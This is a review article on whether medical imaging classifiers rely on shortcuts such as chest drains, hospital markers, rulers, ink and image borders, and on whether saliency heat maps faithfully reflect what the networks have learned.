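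Maguolo and Nanni suggested looking for negative images that resemble the positive ones. DeGrave and colleagues tried this with their Spanish dataset and failed. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, was more encouraging about some shortcuts. It used networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positives from one of those three, BIMCV, but paired them with negatives from elsewhere, so the pairing may have caused the failure.

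Careful data collection can also produce a model that transfers. Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024), in *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, gathered 2.4 million CT images from 12 Japanese emergency centres and cropped them to the lungs. Their single-image model scored 0.989 on validation data and 0.958 on 406 patients set aside for external testing. Those patients had all come to hospital with fever or breathing trouble as suspected COVID-19 cases, so the negatives were realistic. CT images show more than X-rays, and the study does not separate the benefit of cropping from that of better data. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that networks trained to find COVID-19 will always rely on shortcuts.

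Testing a model on X-rays with the lungs hidden gives a different answer from checking whether its heat maps look right. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that the heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. The network still performed differently on internal and external data, which they attributed to dataset bias.

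*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough version of the experiment. It used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and covered five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained some networks on the whole image, some on only the lungs, and some on everything except the lungs. In another version, they blacked out a rectangle around the lungs to hide their outline as well as their contents. Networks trained on these images still scored at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A formula using only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting more information from the margins than those three facts provide.

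The networks trained on whole X-rays also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This does not prove that they ignored the lungs, because lungs cut out on a black background look unlike anything in their training data, and some conditions are visible outside the lungs. To check, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to look for the conditions in the altered images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, and one of these was an enlarged heart, which was still in view. The resident also had trouble with unaltered images, partly because the direction of the X-ray was not given.

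The networks trained on images without lungs lost most of their advantage at another hospital, scoring between 0.51 and 0.63 on whole NIH images. They had not been trained on whole X-rays, which may explain part of the drop. Networks trained on lungs alone did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67, and networks trained on whole images did best for most conditions. Cropping to the lungs is therefore not a reliable fix. The claim that networks can classify chest X-rays without the lungs held up in this new collection, which did not mix sources. Sourget and colleagues also cite Haynes and colleagues, who had earlier found the same for COVID-19 classifiers.

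The same study shows that even when a heat map highlights the right place, it cannot reveal which properties of that place the network uses. To check for glaucoma, an eye disease, doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained without the disc scored close to chance, as they should, and SHAP maps of a network trained on whole images highlighted the disc. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUROC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

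### Drains and pacemakers

Tubes and implants come from treatment rather than from the hospital's equipment, so models can use them as shortcuts in many hospitals. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* found an AUROC gap of 0.08 between images with and without drains when it tested networks on the same collection they were trained on. On X-rays from the NIH, the gap roughly doubled, with an AUROC of 0.655 without drains and 0.811 with them. An external test on patients who mostly had drains would therefore have made the networks look better than they were, a danger DeGrave and colleagues had warned of. The gap appeared at every training set size, from 4,000 images to 24,000.

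More recent networks have the same problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites a test of six models trained on both images and text, all of which did better on X-rays with drains. The paper's own evidence about MedCLIP is less clear. The researchers attached a simple classifier to each of 17 points in the network. On the NIH images, confidence in pneumothorax rose only in the late layers, as it had in earlier work that used artificial red squares as a shortcut. But the rise occurred in patients with and without drains, so it may reflect the disease rather than the drains. On PadChest images, which had very few pneumothorax cases, confidence rose in the early layers instead. The drain labels are also doubtful, since three of the five images the researchers examined were labelled as having no drain but contained one.

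The claim that pneumothorax classifiers rely on drains *held in part*. The model in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* did not show a large gap, and where a gap does appear, it may be because patients with drains have larger collapses. A cleaner test would remove the drain from the image and leave the lung unchanged. Sourget and colleagues cite an image editor by Weng and colleagues that can be used to remove a suspected shortcut in this way and measure the effect.

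Sourget and colleagues' SHAP maps highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker when the network predicted an enlarged heart. The pacemaker is another plausible shortcut, because patients with enlarged hearts more often have one. But Sourget and colleagues do not report removing the pacemaker from the image and running the network again, and their claim about this network was *never retested*.

### A signal with no location

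Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, investigated a signal that, unlike markers, drains and pacemakers, nobody could see. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally thought impossible. The AUROCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training images, and between 0.91 and 0.98 at others. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had reached only 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues thought this might be due to how that study reused a network trained on other data.

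The researchers then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, and diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Combining age, sex, disease and body mass index gave 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, hardly changed the networks' scores. Heat maps did not consistently highlight any region, and when the researchers covered the areas that the maps did highlight, the score fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. When they divided the image into nine squares, the networks did well whichever square was missing, and in most cases did nearly as well with one square as with the whole X-ray. Networks also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

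An auditor relying on heat maps would have found nothing suspicious in these images. Gichoya and colleagues discovered the signal by testing whether they could train a network to predict race. The hospital signal in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was similar, since most parts of an image could identify its source. Heat maps could reveal only one part of that signal, the metal tokens.

Other teams have confirmed that X-rays contain information about race. A network in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* identified race from mammograms with an AUROC of 0.951, compared with the 0.81 that Gichoya and colleagues had reported. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large chest X-ray model encodes race better than radiologists can detect it. Heart ultrasound is an exception. In *Confounders mediate AI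 prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The finding *held up* for X-rays and *held in part* as a claim about medical images in general.

Gichoya and colleagues also claimed that the networks were not relying on differences in how hospitals take the images, but this claim has held up less well. Lotter (2024) reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* that technical settings do affect the predictions. Correcting for them also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in some groups. According to *RadDiff* (2026), the settings contribute to this bias by making some groups' X-rays look less abnormal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found in *Ability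 of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* that part of the signal for race was in a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which contains no anatomy.

The settings are only a partial explanation. Gichoya and colleagues had trained networks on images from a single type of machine and a single hospital location, and the networks could still recognise race. Settings can vary between patients on one machine, so that test does not rule them out, but it makes differences between hospitals unlikely to explain the whole signal. The claim that imaging differences play no part is *contradicted*. *RadDiff* uses a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and concludes that non-biological differences account for most of the signal. Such descriptions can suggest causes, as heat maps do, but nobody has yet measured how accurate the networks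 would be if all the suspected differences were removed together.

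## Skin images: were rulers, ink and image borders to blame?

Skin images contain shortcuts like those in chest X-rays. Dermatologists lay rulers beside moles and draw on the surrounding skin, more often when a lesion worries them. Researchers can add such markers to an image without changing the lesion, so they can test directly whether a network responds to them. Most tests concern melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and the harmless moles that resemble it. Most images come from a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

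### The ruler story

The best-known shortcut in medical AI is treating a ruler in a skin image as a sign of cancer. In 2017 a Stanford team reported in *Nature* that a network trained on about 129,000 images could classify skin cancers roughly as well as dermatologists. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that year that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists mostly measure lesions that look suspicious, so rulers appeared more often beside cancers. Novoa repeated the account in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* and called it "just a small example" of how bias in a dataset can enter an algorithm.

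Neither interview gives figures for how many images had rulers, how many of those showed cancers, or how far a ruler raised the network's score. Researchers who repeat the story usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, several of them from the same team. It responds to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. The *Nature* paper does not mention rulers, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out. That essay traces a similar and probably false story, about a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, and finds it unclear how the Stanford team noticed the ruler problem or whether they fixed it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the claim that adds rulers to the Stanford network's images or removes them.

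Novoa had described a network that used a ruler as one cue among others, which could still have been relying on the lesion itself. Others made a stronger claim. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, a network for malignant skin lesions turned out "to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler". The cardiologist Eric Topol, in a post preserved by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of papers, called the ruler the classic "fake out" and said it occurred in the *Nature* paper.

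*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also questions whether relying on rulers would do any harm, since dermatologists will keep measuring the lesions that worry them and a ruler may therefore stay informative in the clinic. That is a fair point if the tool is used by the same kind of doctor who took the training pictures. But Novoa hoped for a smartphone version that consumers could use, and a ruler that someone puts beside their own mole doesn't show that a dermatologist found the mole suspicious.

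### Ink and scale bars on the same moles

The ruler story lacks a controlled test, but Winkler and colleagues (2019) ran one for surgical ink. They gave a commercial network two images of each of 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles), one with ink on the surrounding skin and one without. The network correctly called 90 of the 107 moles harmless without ink (a specificity of 84.1%) but only 49 with it (45.8%). Cropping out the ink helped, although Winkler and colleagues warned that an experienced dermatologist would have to do the cropping to avoid losing important parts of the image.

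In 2021 Winkler and colleagues turned to scale bars, the printed rulers that many dermatoscopes leave in the picture. According to Physician's Weekly, the study used seven sets of images of the same 130 lesions, either without a scale bar or with digitally added bars from various manufacturers. The network they tested, Moleanalyzer-Pro, was approved for sale and had been trained on more than 150,000 images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, describe the resulting bias as similar in size to that caused by ink. They also report that the effect of the digital bars did not differ significantly from that of real rulers on the skin.

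These intervention tests used the same lesion in both pictures, so differences between lesions cannot explain the result. The claim that rulers and ink can change a melanoma classifier's output *held up*. The tests do not show that the commercial network relied on ink instead of the lesion, because it still classified almost half of the inked moles as benign.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* doubts that the ink result shows a fault in the training data. If doctors mark the lesions they find suspicious, the ink is real information about the lesion, and a network that uses it may do better on actual patients. Only a trial in several hospitals could settle this. However, a doctor who wants a second opinion gains little from a network that bases its answer partly on the doctor's own marks. A clinic that inks every lesion before removing it would also get many false alarms.

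The usual test score, AUROC, only partly reflects this kind of fault. If ink raised every lesion's score by the same amount, the lesions' ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but many more harmless moles would cross the threshold for a warning. Specificity at a fixed threshold shows this damage much better.

### Recreating the fault and reducing it

The commercial network and its training data are proprietary, so outsiders could not find out why it responded to ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to reproduce this behaviour in their own networks. They began with 35,574 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public archive supplies the images for most research in this field. To build in a bias towards ink, they removed the harmless lesions that had ink beside them and duplicated the inked melanomas 20 times, altering each copy slightly. They made a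 second training set in the same way for rulers, with 18 duplications. They trained each network six times from different random starts and tested it on the Heidelberg lesions. The Heidelberg team had not shared its scale-bar images, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei added rulers to the plain images.

The average AUROC fell from 0.990 on plain images to 0.902 on inked ones, and from 0.999 to 0.831 on images with rulers. Skewed training data are therefore enough to cause drops like those Winkler and colleagues found. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose the amount of skew to match those drops, so the match is not evidence that the commercial network had learned from similar data. It also doesn't show how strongly a network trained on the ordinary archive would respond to ink.

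They then tried to make the networks ignore the markers. The early layers of such a network turn an image into a list of features, and a final layer uses the list to predict melanoma. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei attached a second classifier that used the same list to predict whether the image contained ink. Training improved this second classifier while also changing the features so that it would fail. One method does this by reversing the sign of the ink classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature layers, so that an adjustment that would have helped to detect ink now hinders it. Another adds a penalty

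$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k$$

where n is the number of options (here two, ink or no ink) and pₖ is the probability that the second classifier gives to option k. The penalty is smallest when every option gets the same probability, which is what happens when the features give no clue.

Reversing the gradient worked best for ink, raising the AUROC on marked images from 0.902 to 0.957. For rulers, combining the two methods raised it from 0.831 to 0.958. Scores on plain images hardly changed. The markers still reduced performance somewhat, and the method only works for markers that someone has thought of and labelled in every training image.

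An earlier attempt by Bissoto and two co-workers, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020), was less successful. They tried to remove seven kinds of artefact at once by gradient reversal, and tested the networks on what they called trap sets, in which artefacts that predict one diagnosis in training predict the opposite one in testing. A network that ignores the artefacts should not be misled. They concluded that the method was not ready. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that Bissoto's group never tested the seven separately, so a problem with one component could have spoiled the result.

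*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) examined the colourful patches that appear beside harmless moles in the SONIC collection. The test checks whether a classifier's output still varies with a feature among images that have the same diagnosis. It found that classifiers had learned to associate the patches with harmless moles. This is weaker evidence than the ink experiment, because the test observes the output without changing the image. But the error it points to is more dangerous, because a network that uses a patch as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a melanoma next to one.

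### Hiding the lesion

Experiments on rulers and ink can only implicate markers that somebody already suspects. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) instead hid the lesion, an approach others later applied to the lungs in chest X-rays. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

They removed the medical information in three steps. First they blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, which dermatologists check for irregular borders. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle just large enough to hide it. The rectangle still revealed the size of the lesion, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. So in the last version they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels, or 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They trained and tested a new network on each version.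 As a check, they also trained one on completely black images, and it scored 0.5, the result expected from guessing.

The paper shows most of its scores only in plots, but Bissoto listed the numbers in 2020. On the ISIC images, the AUROC was 0.863 for whole images, 0.773 with the lesion blacked out, 0.771 with a rectangle over it, and 0.711 with at least 70% of the image covered. A network trained on ISIC images and tested on the Atlas still scored 0.715 with the largest rectangles. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks must be using patterns introduced when the images were taken or collected, and that the two collections may share these patterns.

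Bissoto and colleagues found it shocking that a network could beat dermatologists without seeing the lesion. Their figure for dermatologists, 0.67, comes from a different study, in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 ISIC images. The network was tested on a different set of images, and the choice of images affects scores a great deal. On the Atlas, a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use scored 0.917, which they attribute to the clear teaching examples in that collection. The comparison with dermatologists therefore adds little to the finding that the network did better than chance.

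They also tried adding medical information. Maps showing where each lesion had structures such as streaks or globules did not improve a network given the whole image. Networks given only these structures did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. Bissoto and colleagues took this as a sign that the dataset obscures medical patterns that a network should be able to learn. But, as they acknowledge, the ISIC maps cover only five kinds of structure and are less detailed than the notes in the Atlas. The maps may also add little when the network's input already includes the lesion.

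### What the size of the rectangle gives away

The experiment assumes that the rectangles removed all medically relevant information. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, questioned the use of rectangles and tried masks that preserve the lesion's shape. These masks cannot be used to determine whether artefacts are to blame, because dermatologists use the lesion's shape and it is still visible.

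Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) raised a more damaging objection in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used the fraction of each picture filled by the lesion as the probability of melanoma, with no network making the diagnosis. They did the same with the rectangle around the lesion, and again after making every rectangle fill at least 70% of the picture. They tested these measures on 10,426 images from later ISIC collections and 25,849 from a hospital in Modena, Italy. The table compares the scores with those of the networks given the corresponding images.

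| What is left of the lesion | Network trained on the altered images (Bissoto) | Size alone, ISIC (Bolelli and colleagues) | Size alone, Modena (Bolelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its outline | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| A rectangle around it | 0.771 | 0.715 | 0.692 |
| A rectangle covering at least 70% | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

The claim that no medical information was left in the pictures is *contradicted*, because the rectangles still reveal something about the lesion's size. Size alone scores 0.715 with the ordinary rectangles, so most of the network's advantage over guessing could have come from a feature that dermatologists consider relevant. Even the largest rectangles reveal some size information, because Bissoto and colleagues left a rectangle bigger than the minimum if the lesion needed one. In Bolelli and colleagues' ISIC images, with a threshold chosen on separate data,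 these rectangles were enough to flag 40% of the melanomas and only 17% of the other lesions.

The objection explains only part of the result, however. Bolelli and colleagues' size-based score of 0.715 is for the ordinary rectangles, for which the network scored 0.771. It is not comparable with the 0.712 they quote from Bissoto, which is for the largest rectangles. For those, size gives 0.622, which accounts for a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing, so something else must explain the rest.

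The gap between the two scores need not be an artefact. Bolelli and colleagues' rule uses only area, while a network can also use a rectangle's proportions and position. Some rectangles in the original experiment ran off the edge of the image because the lesion was off-centre. The two teams also used different ISIC images, so the difference between their scores is only a rough estimate of what area leaves unexplained. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would cover the same pixels in every image and exclude any lesion too large to fit.

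It is also doubtful whether size should count as medical information. Doctors care about a lesion's diameter in millimetres, but dermatoscopes magnify by different amounts and most images have no scale, so the network mostly has to rely on how much of the frame the lesion fills. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that this may predict melanoma partly because large, irregular cancers with blurred borders are hard to fit into the picture. If so, the signal comes from how the picture is taken as well as from the disease. The signal held at the Modena hospital, which makes it more robust than a marker found in only one collection. It would probably not hold in a phone app, where the user decides how close to hold the camera.

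Bolelli and colleagues also argue that networks learn the signs dermatologists look for. They trained networks on images with one sign removed at a time, for example by making the lesion symmetrical or the picture grey. The better network scored 0.967 on unaltered images and at least 0.945 after any one of these changes. A network given only the lesion's silhouette scored 0.802, so a network could reach Bissoto's score of 0.773, obtained with the outline visible, without using artefacts. The rest of the evidence is ambiguous. Turning a picture grey does not remove a ruler, so a network that relied on rulers would also pass that test.

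Bolelli and colleagues recognise the problem and use Grad-CAM heat maps to try to resolve it. They describe the maps as clinically validated, but later concede that reading them is subjective and that the maps cannot support general conclusions. As with the optic disc in the glaucoma images, a highlighted border does not show which of its properties the network uses. The maps also come from their own networks, so they are not evidence about what Bissoto's networks used.

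One of their experiments limits this explanation. They cropped or padded every picture until the lesion filled 80% of it, which removed the difference in size, and the two networks did about as well as before (0.972 against 0.967, and 0.955 against 0.957). Size therefore seems unnecessary when the lesion is visible, though it may help when the lesion is hidden.

Few of the Modena images contain the suspected shortcuts (7% have a ruler, 1.9% have ink and none have coloured patches), so they provide another test of whether networks rely on them. The better network's score fell from 0.967 to 0.798 on these images. The lack of shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could different cameras, lighting or patients. Bolelli and colleagues call the result satisfactory because it exceeds the dermatologists' 0.67. Bissoto and colleagues had used the same unsuitable benchmark to reach the opposite conclusion.

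### Cameras and clinics

If some of the remaining signal in the margins is an artefact, the camera is a plausible source. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei learned from ISIC staff that an image's dimensions are linked to the clinic it came from. They therefore used image size as a stand-in for the instrument and trained networks to discard information about it, as they had for ink. A network that had been relying on the instrument should then do better on images from elsewhere.

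The result depended on the design of the network. With one design, the AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.857 on ordinary photographs from Asan, which has more varied patients than the ISIC archive, but barely changed on the Atlas's dermatoscope images. With another design, the same method lowered the AUROC on all five test sets. So some melanoma networks may well use traces of the camera, but this experiment is only indirect evidence, and it did not involve hiding the lesion.

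Bissoto and colleagues' broader claim, that melanoma networks exploit artefacts in these collections, *held in part*. Reimers's findings on coloured patches support it for one collection, and the instrument results support it unevenly. The hidden-lesion experiment made the claim well known but is no longer strong evidence for it.

### What five classifiers had in common

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which suspected feature to test. DeGrave and colleagues instead used image generators to select the features in their audit of five skin classifiers. Because a generator may also change features that don't affect the classifier, they modified an existing method so that training would allow only changes that moved the classifier's output in the desired direction. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two datasets, and the dermatologists compared thousands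 of the resulting pairs of benign and malignant versions.

The classifiers agreed most about the lesion itself. Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most of the pairs. It nearly always shifted the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. In dermatoscope images, darker pigment shifted its prediction towards a harmless lesion. More colours also typically shifted predictions towards melanoma.

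The classifiers differed much more in how they responded to the skin around the lesion. Brown spots in the background made some more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Hair usually made a harmless prediction more likely in dermatoscope images but could make a malignant one more likely in ordinary photographs. Pinker images made DeepDerm more likely to predict a harmless lesion, but made Scanoma, a smartphone app, more likely to predict melanoma. Findings about the background in one classifier therefore don't reliably apply to another, even one that does the same task.

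Darker background skin had a more consistent and more worrying effect. In ordinary photographs it shifted the predictions of all five classifiers towards melanoma, most noticeably those of the one trained only on light skin. This might help to explain an earlier finding that such classifiers do worse on dark skin. But the darkening was sometimes a shadow, or a rim that in effect made the lesion larger, rather than a change of skin tone.

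DeepDerm is a reproduction of the Stanford classifier from the ruler story, trained on the original data. Rulers are not among the ten most prominent features that DeGrave and colleagues list for either dataset. This is weak evidence against Novoa's account, because how often a feature appears depends partly on how many images it is relevant to and how easily the generator can draw it. A direct test would be to paste rulers into DeepDerm's images, as Winkler and colleagues did for the commercial network.

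DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinkness directly. They used a computer to shift only the colour of 20,260 images and recorded each classifier's output. The outputs changed in the directions that the dermatologists' descriptions had implied, with DeepDerm's falling by as much as 0.17. This supported the claim about colour, which heat maps would probably have missed because a tint covers the whole picture. The effect matters in practice because a different lamp or camera setting can produce the same shift.

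In this audit, a classifier's agreement with dermatologists was a poor guide to its accuracy. The dermatologists judged which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma, and their answers matched Scanoma's most closely, but other classifiers were better at telling melanomas from harmless lesions.

Most of the audit's other findings, including those about hair, brown spots and skin texture, were never retested. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to change most of these features one at a time.

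## Do heat maps reflect what the model has learned?

In the studies of chest X-rays and skin images, the strongest evidence that a network used a suspected feature came from editing the images, because a heat map alone could not show this. Most published heat maps are never checked this way, so researchers have also tested the methods that produce them. If a method produces nearly the same map for a trained network and an untrained one, its maps cannot be evidence of what a network has learned.

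### Scrambling the weights

The best-known test of this kind comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew a trained network's heat map for an image, then replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and drew the map again. They continued layer by layer towards the input until nothing the network had learned was left. For a large network trained on everyday photographs, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

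After each step they measure how much the new map resembles the original. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order. Another is structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 if the images are identical.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, and theirs matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of them, but it does no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

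Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in these tests. Guided Backpropagation failed them because its maps did not change, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The method computes a gradient map but discards the negative values at each layer, which sharpens the picture. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

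Part of the reason is that even an untrained network can produce heat maps that show edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this happens in a network with a single layer, which slides a filter three pixels wide over the image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which units around it are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. The heat map therefore outlines the objects in the image even if the filter's values are random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no training, produced pictures that looked much like some of the heat maps. In a medical image, the edges include the borders of organs and lesions, so a doctor could easily find such a map convincing.

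### Objections to the test

The results for Integrated Gradients were harder to interpret. This method starts from a baseline, often a black image, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. For a network F, an image x and a baseline x′, pixel i gets the score

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the shape of a bird in one photograph was still visible in the heat map. But when they took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost at once.

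Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop Integrated Gradients, had raised this issue in *A Note about*, a response to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They pointed out that with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the image scores zero, whatever the network. They examined images of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of this kind are black, so any two maps of the same digit agree about most of the image. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of the entries, in the same places in both lists, are set to zero.

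When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' heat maps fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because the heat map formula multiplies by the image. Random numbers multiplied by the image gave about the same correlation. When they included all the pixels but kept the signs of the heat map values, the correlation fell to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly's argument answers the criticism of the scores better than the criticism of the heat maps. They say they have not shown that the methods are trustworthy, and they agree that people look at the heat maps and not the scores. A heat map that shows only the size of each score hides its sign, and the signs changed most when the network changed. They discussed only Integrated Gradients, so the result for Guided Backpropagation still stood.

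Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined Guided Backpropagation. When a picture contains only a digit, there is nothing else to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network could produce similar maps even if the method works. They designed tasks in which the correct map was known in advance. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and both were right 99% of the time. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

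On Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that mattered, and the maps from untrained networks looked different. Failing the test on ordinary photographs is therefore not enough to rule out a method. But their evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. They accept the principle behind the test, though they worry that it is too easy to pass, since both methods passed. And on the ordinary images, someone looking at a Guided Backpropagation map still could not tell whether it came from a trained network.

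A map should also stay the same when the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had tested this a year before the weight-scrambling paper, with Adebayo as a co-author. They added the same pattern m to every image and corrected for it in the network's first layer. A unit in that layer multiplies the input by its weights w and adds a constant b. Replacing b with b − wᵀm cancels the added pattern:

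$$w^\top (x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The original and altered networks gave identical outputs, so their heat maps should have been identical too. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, but layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplying the gradient by the input failed. When the shift m darkened every pixel by the same amount, Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. When m was a checkerboard, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline tested, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat maps.

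Guided Backpropagation thus passed a test that requires the map to stay the same and failed one that requires it to change, as expected of a method that mainly traces edges. The failures matter for medical images because hospitals store them differently. In Zech and colleagues' data, for example, one department's X-rays had inverted greys. Kindermans and colleagues suggest standardising the pixel values, which solves the simplest cases but not all cases.

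### The same test on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which Adebayo also co-authored, applied weight scrambling to radiology. The study tested eight saliency methods on 10,675 chest X-rays from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. Both datasets mark where the disease is, the first with outlines and the second with boxes.

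Arun and colleagues used four criteria. Localisation is how well the map matches the marked area. Randomisation is Adebayo and colleagues' test. Repeatability is how similar the maps are when the same network design is trained twice, and reproducibility is how similar they are between two designs. For three of the criteria, they set a low standard and a high one. The high standard was the performance of a network trained specifically to locate the disease. The table shows how many methods failed.

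| Criterion | Standard | Failed on pneumothorax (of 8) | Failed on pneumonia (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Average of all the marked areas | 7 | 7 |
| Localisation | Trained locator | 8 | 8 |
| Randomisation | Similarity between maps of different X-rays | 5 | 2 |
| Repeatability | Structural similarity of 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Repeatability | Trained locator | 8 | 7 |
| Reproducibility | Structural similarity of 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
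| Reproducibility | Trained locator | 8 | 8 |

Arun and colleagues scored localisation by treating each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel was diseased and calculating the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map highlights all of the marked area and nothing else. The methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for pneumothorax, where the trained locator scored 0.404, and between 0.160 and 0.519 for pneumonia, where it scored 0.596. Seven of the eight methods did no better than the average of the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. For SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, an untrained network's maps located pneumonia better than the trained network's did.

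These scores support Arun and colleagues' advice to train a locator if the aim is to find the disease. They are weaker evidence about whether the heat maps are faithful, because the locators had learned from marked areas, while the networks behind the heat maps had learned only from labels. Also, if a network relied on a chest drain, a faithful map could score poorly, because much of the drain may lie outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this.

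Repeatability is also an imperfect guide to faithfulness. Retrained networks often produce different maps for brain scans, but each map can be faithful to its own network. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels, had the best localisation and repeatability but failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps may be stable partly because they depend so little on what the network has learned.

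The randomisation results for X-rays do not match those for photographs. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both X-ray datasets, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that they failed. Plain gradients, which had passed, failed on the pneumothorax images. The threshold for passing may explain some of this difference. A method passed if the map from the scrambled network resembled the original less than maps of two different X-rays typically resembled each other. This threshold varies by method, and it is hard to meet if a method's maps are so noisy that they already have little in common.

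On X-rays of the arm, results on the same four criteria differed again. Only plain gradients and two versions of Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM failed it, and no method met all four criteria. The claim that heat maps depend on the network's weights *held in part* for Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, since each has passed on some data and failed on other data.

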